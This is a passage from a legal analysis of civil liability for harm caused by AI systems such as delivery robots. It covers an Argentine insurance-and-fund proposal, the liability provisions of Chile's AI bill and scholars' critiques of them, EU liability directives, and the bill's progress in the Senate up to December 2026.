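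That condition preserves part of the incentive to take care, because a maker that ignores the standards faces ordinary liability. A maker that meets them has less reason to go further, and how much less depends on who finances the scheme. If taxpayers do, the maker pays nothing extra when its robots injure more people. If makers contribute according to their accident records, they still have a reason to prevent injuries.

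Mascitti (2022), in *La insuficiencia de la causalidad como presupuesto de la responsabilidad civil*, proposes that Argentina combine insurance with a fund. Companies that put autonomous systems on the market would have to insure against the foreseeable damage they cause. The premium would become a production cost that customers bear through prices. A state-run fund would cover unforeseeable damage, with contributions from the companies that market, direct, control or use the systems. Designers, makers, owners and operators would owe the victim nothing for such damage because, Mascitti argues, these systems act on correlations in data that people cannot fully predict.

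The proposal's great advantage is that the pedestrian would receive money either way. But companies would have a strong interest in calling accidents unforeseeable, because the fund would then pay. They would also have less reason to investigate how their robots might fail, since what a company can foresee depends partly on how hard it looks. Argentine law presents a further difficulty. Under a rule Mascitti himself cites in a footnote, a debtor remains liable for an unforeseeable event if it is part of the inherent risk of the thing or activity, and unpredictable behaviour looks very much like an inherent risk of a machine that learns.

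Insurers can preserve the incentive to take care by charging accident-prone companies more, but a fund with equal contributions nearly removes it. Suppose 50 delivery firms share the fund's costs equally, and one of them could run its robots more slowly. Doing so would cost the firm 5 million pesos a year in lost business and prevent injuries that cost the fund 10 million. Society would benefit, but the firm's contribution would fall by only 200,000 pesos, so it would keep its robots at full speed. Raising each firm's contribution in line with the claims it causes would largely solve this problem. For the firms, the fund would then work much like strict liability with compulsory insurance.

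## What does Chile's artificial intelligence bill say about damage, and what does Amunátegui make of it?

Chile's AI bill goes less far on damage than the insurance and fund proposals. President Gabriel Boric's government sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in May 2024 with an explanatory message, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024). The Chamber merged the bill, Boletín 16.821-19, with Boletín 15.869-19, which members of Congress had introduced in 2023. The government's bill is modelled mainly on the European Union's AI Act, which imposes more duties where AI could do more harm.

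The 2024 text sorted AI systems into four categories. Its fines are in UTM, a unit of account whose value in pesos follows inflation.

| Category | What it covered | Highest fine |
|---|---|---:|
| Unacceptable risk | Banned systems, such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation | 20,000 UTM |
| High risk | Systems with a significant risk of harming health, safety, fundamental rights, consumers or the environment | 10,000 UTM |
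| Limited risk | Systems that might mislead the people who interact with them | 5,000 UTM |
| No evident risk | Everything else | None tied to the category |

The delivery robot would probably count as high-risk because it can injure people. The companies behind it would then have to manage risks, keep records, and provide human oversight and cybersecurity. But fines go to the state, so the pedestrian with the broken arm would still have to sue for compensation.

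### What the 2024 text offered the victim

Under Article 28, anyone who suffered damage from the use of an AI system could sue its operator. The court could order the operator to stop the harmful acts, pay compensation, prevent the infringement from continuing and publish the judgment in a newspaper. Article 29 sent these claims to summary procedure, a faster kind of trial. The Corte Suprema's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024), a report to the Chamber from Chile's highest court, supports that choice.

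"Operator" covered five roles: the provider, who develops a system to market it or put it into service; the deployer, who uses a system for non-private purposes; the importer; the distributor; and a provider's authorised representative in Chile. The robot's maker would be a provider, and the delivery firm would be a deployer.

Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern (2025), in *Problemas para la puesta en práctica del régimen de responsabilidad civil*, see an advantage in this breadth. In July 2024 the Supreme Court held that under consumer law victims must normally sue the supplier they have a contract with, and can sue the maker only if a provision expressly allows it. Article 28 would have avoided that obstacle.

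They also see a serious gap in the bill's lack of a liability rule for users. Their examples are someone who prompts a system to generate harmful content and a company that hires AI to improve its processes. The first is a real gap, but the second example seems mistaken, since a company that uses AI in its business is a deployer. A less obvious gap concerns "technology providers", who supply deployers with software components or pre-trained models. The bill defined them separately but left them out of the list of operators, so a victim might have had to sue them under the Civil Code.

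The bill also left unclear who could claim. It defined an "affected person" as a natural person harmed by exposure to an AI system, and Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern conclude that it did not protect companies, even one defamed by an AI system. However, Article 28 referred only to "the person" who suffers damage, which a court could read more broadly. The bill also did not make clear whether victims had to be using the system themselves. The two lawyers think bystanders should be able to sue, but the pedestrian could do so only if a court agreed.

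### Did the victim have to prove fault?

Neither article mentioned fault, but the government described the claim as fault-based in its message. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern therefore conclude that the ordinary fault rule would apply, though the judge would expect more care from the operator of a riskier system.

Breaking the statute might not be enough to show fault. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone is at fault because the rule exists to prevent that kind of accident. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern think the bill's duties were too loosely connected to damage for a breach to show fault in this way. Their example is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Neglecting that duty could hardly injure anyone, but the example suits their argument unusually well. If the robot's maker neglected cybersecurity and a hacker steered the robot into the pedestrian,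 the breach would look much more like running a red light.

Diez Ringele makes a stronger objection. He argues that the long list of operators was meant to help victims, but that under a fault rule it leaves them to work out which operator was careless. The bill had no rule making operators jointly liable, so the pedestrian would have to rely on Article 2317 of the Civil Code and prove that two or more operators had committed the wrong. He thinks the drafters borrowed the list from European texts on strict liability, where it makes sense because nobody has to find the careless party.

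His solution is again Article 2329 of the Code, which he reads as presuming fault in dangerous activities. Whether an activity is dangerous, and whether a system is high-risk under the bill, both depend on how likely and how serious the harm is, so he would treat high-risk systems as a kind of dangerous activity. The pedestrian could then sue any operator, who would be liable unless it proved that it took due care, that the event was unforeseeable, or that the victim or a third party was solely to blame. Diez Ringele thinks the article also presumes causation, though jurists disagree. If he is right, a distributor who merely sold the robot would have to prove that it wasn't liable, which seems harsh.

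Diez Ringele also reports two suggestions on liability from *Arcana Technicae*. Amunátegui raises the possibility of applying the rules on damage by animals, which preserve the essence of the Roman *actio de pauperiem*. That action required the owner of an animal that did damage to pay or hand it over, even if the owner had not been careless. The modern Article 2326 excuses a careful owner, so the analogy alone does not commit Amunátegui to strict liability. He also points out that an operator who has had to pay, and who is also a consumer, can use Article 47 of the consumer law to recover the money from the producer, importer or first distributor. This could help a family whose robot injures a neighbour, but probably not a large delivery firm.

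One provision, Article 21, did come close to strict liability. It would have made developers who tested AI in a state-run trial scheme liable for any harm their experiments caused to third parties. The article did not mention fault, although the government presented it as a way to ensure sufficient care. A pedestrian hit by a robot being tested might therefore have found it easier to claim compensation than one hit by the finished product.

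### Did the Chamber keep these rules?

The Chamber probably dropped Articles 28 and 29. Amunátegui and colleagues report that the bill had 32 permanent articles when the government introduced it and 18 when it reached the Senate. They list risk categories, support for innovation, confidentiality, infringements and penalties among its remaining contents, but not civil liability. They also complain that the risk system gives injured people no way to obtain compensation.

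Article 28 relied on ordinary fault, so its removal would hurt victims less than it may seem. The pedestrian could still sue under the Civil Code, but without the guarantee of a faster trial. The text that Amunátegui and colleagues quote still mentions damage, since it counts injury to a person or their property as an "incident". It also classifies uses of AI rather than systems, so the same model could fall into different categories depending on how someone uses it.

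### What Amunátegui and his co-authors object to

The three authors mainly object that the bill regulates a technology whose risks depend on its use. They compare the bill to a framework law for electricity or mathematics. A chatbot that handles customer complaints raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They would instead amend the laws of each sector, starting with consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices.

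They would also abolish the bill's risk categories, infringements and fines. They argue that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that the regulator lacks the staff and money to supervise so much. They are surprised that the bill does not address tampering with training data, which they consider particularly serious. They propose common technical standards for how developers build and train models, and would require public bodies to audit a system before using it to allocate benefits.

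Amunátegui and colleagues report that the Science Ministry defends the bill by saying it requires no prior authorisation. Companies can deploy most systems and must then meet requirements that depend on how the systems are used. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a slide presentation on the bill, adds that the proposal took account of discussions with parliamentary advisers, Senate experts and industry. The ministry's defence partly answers the charge that the bill would make innovators wait for permission, but it does not help someone who has already been hurt.

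### What they recommend on liability

Amunátegui and colleagues want existing civil law to govern damage from AI and think special rules would be counterproductive. Claimants would have to prove causation, damage and, normally, fault. They reject broad strict liability because it would discourage companies from entering the market. Their wording is sometimes loose. They explain proven fault by saying that "la diligencia debe probarse" (diligence must be proved), which taken literally would put the burden of proof on the defendant. They also expect courts to develop "criterios de responsabilidad objetiva", which would normally mean criteria of strict liability. They may mean objective criteria, since they reject broad strict liability elsewhere.

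They allow exceptions. Sector-specific laws could presume fault, for example when the harm was highly foreseeable and the defendant had significant control over the risk and broke recognised standards. If an operator failed to keep traceable records or destroyed technical evidence, a court could also accept probabilistic proof of causation and shift the burden of proof. This would help the pedestrian if the robot's logs had disappeared, but not if the logs were complete and nobody could explain them.

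Liability would focus on training, especially whether the data were suitable and good enough. Legislation could set duties to inform, keep records and test in proportion to foreseeable harm, with different levels of care for developers, suppliers, integrators, professional users and end users. The differences between roles matter because some accidents, such as one caused by the delivery firm's choice of street, have little to do with training. An identifiable person or organisation would always have to be responsible for using the system.

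The proposal that would affect victims most is a safe harbour. If a company were certified as complying with international standards, the law would presume it had taken due care. The authors name ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute. They think the safe harbour would encourage good engineering and give courts technical evidence.

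In an ordinary fault case, the presumption would change little at first, since the pedestrian already has to prove carelessness. It would matter most where Article 2329 now presumes fault, because the certificate would favour the company and could take away the pedestrian's main advantage. A certificate is weak evidence about a particular accident. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could meet it and still test a robot badly on crowded pavements. A better safe harbour would require tests related to the accident and let the victim rebut the presumption with evidence that the company had ignored a known danger.

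Removing the risk categories would also weaken Diez Ringele's solution, since he uses the high-risk category to identify dangerous activities. A court could still call a robot dangerous, but without the statute's support. Without the bill's fines, companies' incentive to take care would depend more on damages claims. Amunátegui and colleagues acknowledge that this is a difficulty, because digital technology can cause small losses to many people, none of whom has much reason to sue. If a pricing system overcharges 100,000 customers by 500 pesos each, the total is 50 million pesos, but no customer would go to court alone over 500. Collective consumer actions can help with such losses, although they do not propose extending them.

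### What Chile could borrow from Europe

Diez Ringele recommended borrowing from the European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The proposal would have kept fault as the basis of liability but let claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant refused to disclose that evidence, the court could presume a breach of duty. In some cases it could also presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Chile could still adopt these rules, but no European court has tested them.

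The new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, became law in 2024. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider the product's ability to keep learning. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise from later updates under their control.

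The injured pedestrian would not need a contract with anyone, and the court could order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume a defect or causation that the pedestrian had shown to be likely. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses, so the clients whose trading program lost 100 million pesos would need another basis for their claim.

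Amunátegui and colleagues write that no country, not even the EU, has a specific regime for damage from AI. That is true of a regime for AI alone, but it understates how far the EU's Product Liability Directive already applies to AI. They do not discuss a Chilean version of the directive limited to defective products, though it would be narrower than the "broad" strict liability they reject and would fit their preference for amending existing laws.

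### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The bill is still in the Senate, its second chamber. In August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that President José Antonio Kast's government wants to replace the whole text. Science minister Ximena Lincolao called Boric's version "incongruente" (incoherent) and looked to the United States and Singapore for a model more favourable to investment. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that her version would have no risk categories, as Amunátegui and his co-authors also recommend. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, Corvalán (2026) reported experts' warnings that cutting bureaucracy should not leave people's rights unprotected.

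The Senate's science committee had not received the replacement when it approved the existing bill in general on 26 October, according to Gandolfi's *Ley de IA en Chile* (2026). CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* reported that the vote was unanimous and left the bill ready for the full Senate. The committee set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, subject to the full Senate's approval. In November, Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) described technical, legal and budgetary objections within the government to the minister's draft, including objections to a tax break for technology firms.

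Some confusion about the bill's stage may come from a different bill, on deepfakes, which the Chamber approved in general by 128 votes in July 2026. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) described that bill as one that regulates AI. The bill discussed here had already left the Chamber by December 2025, and there were no reports of a full Senate vote on it by early December 2026.
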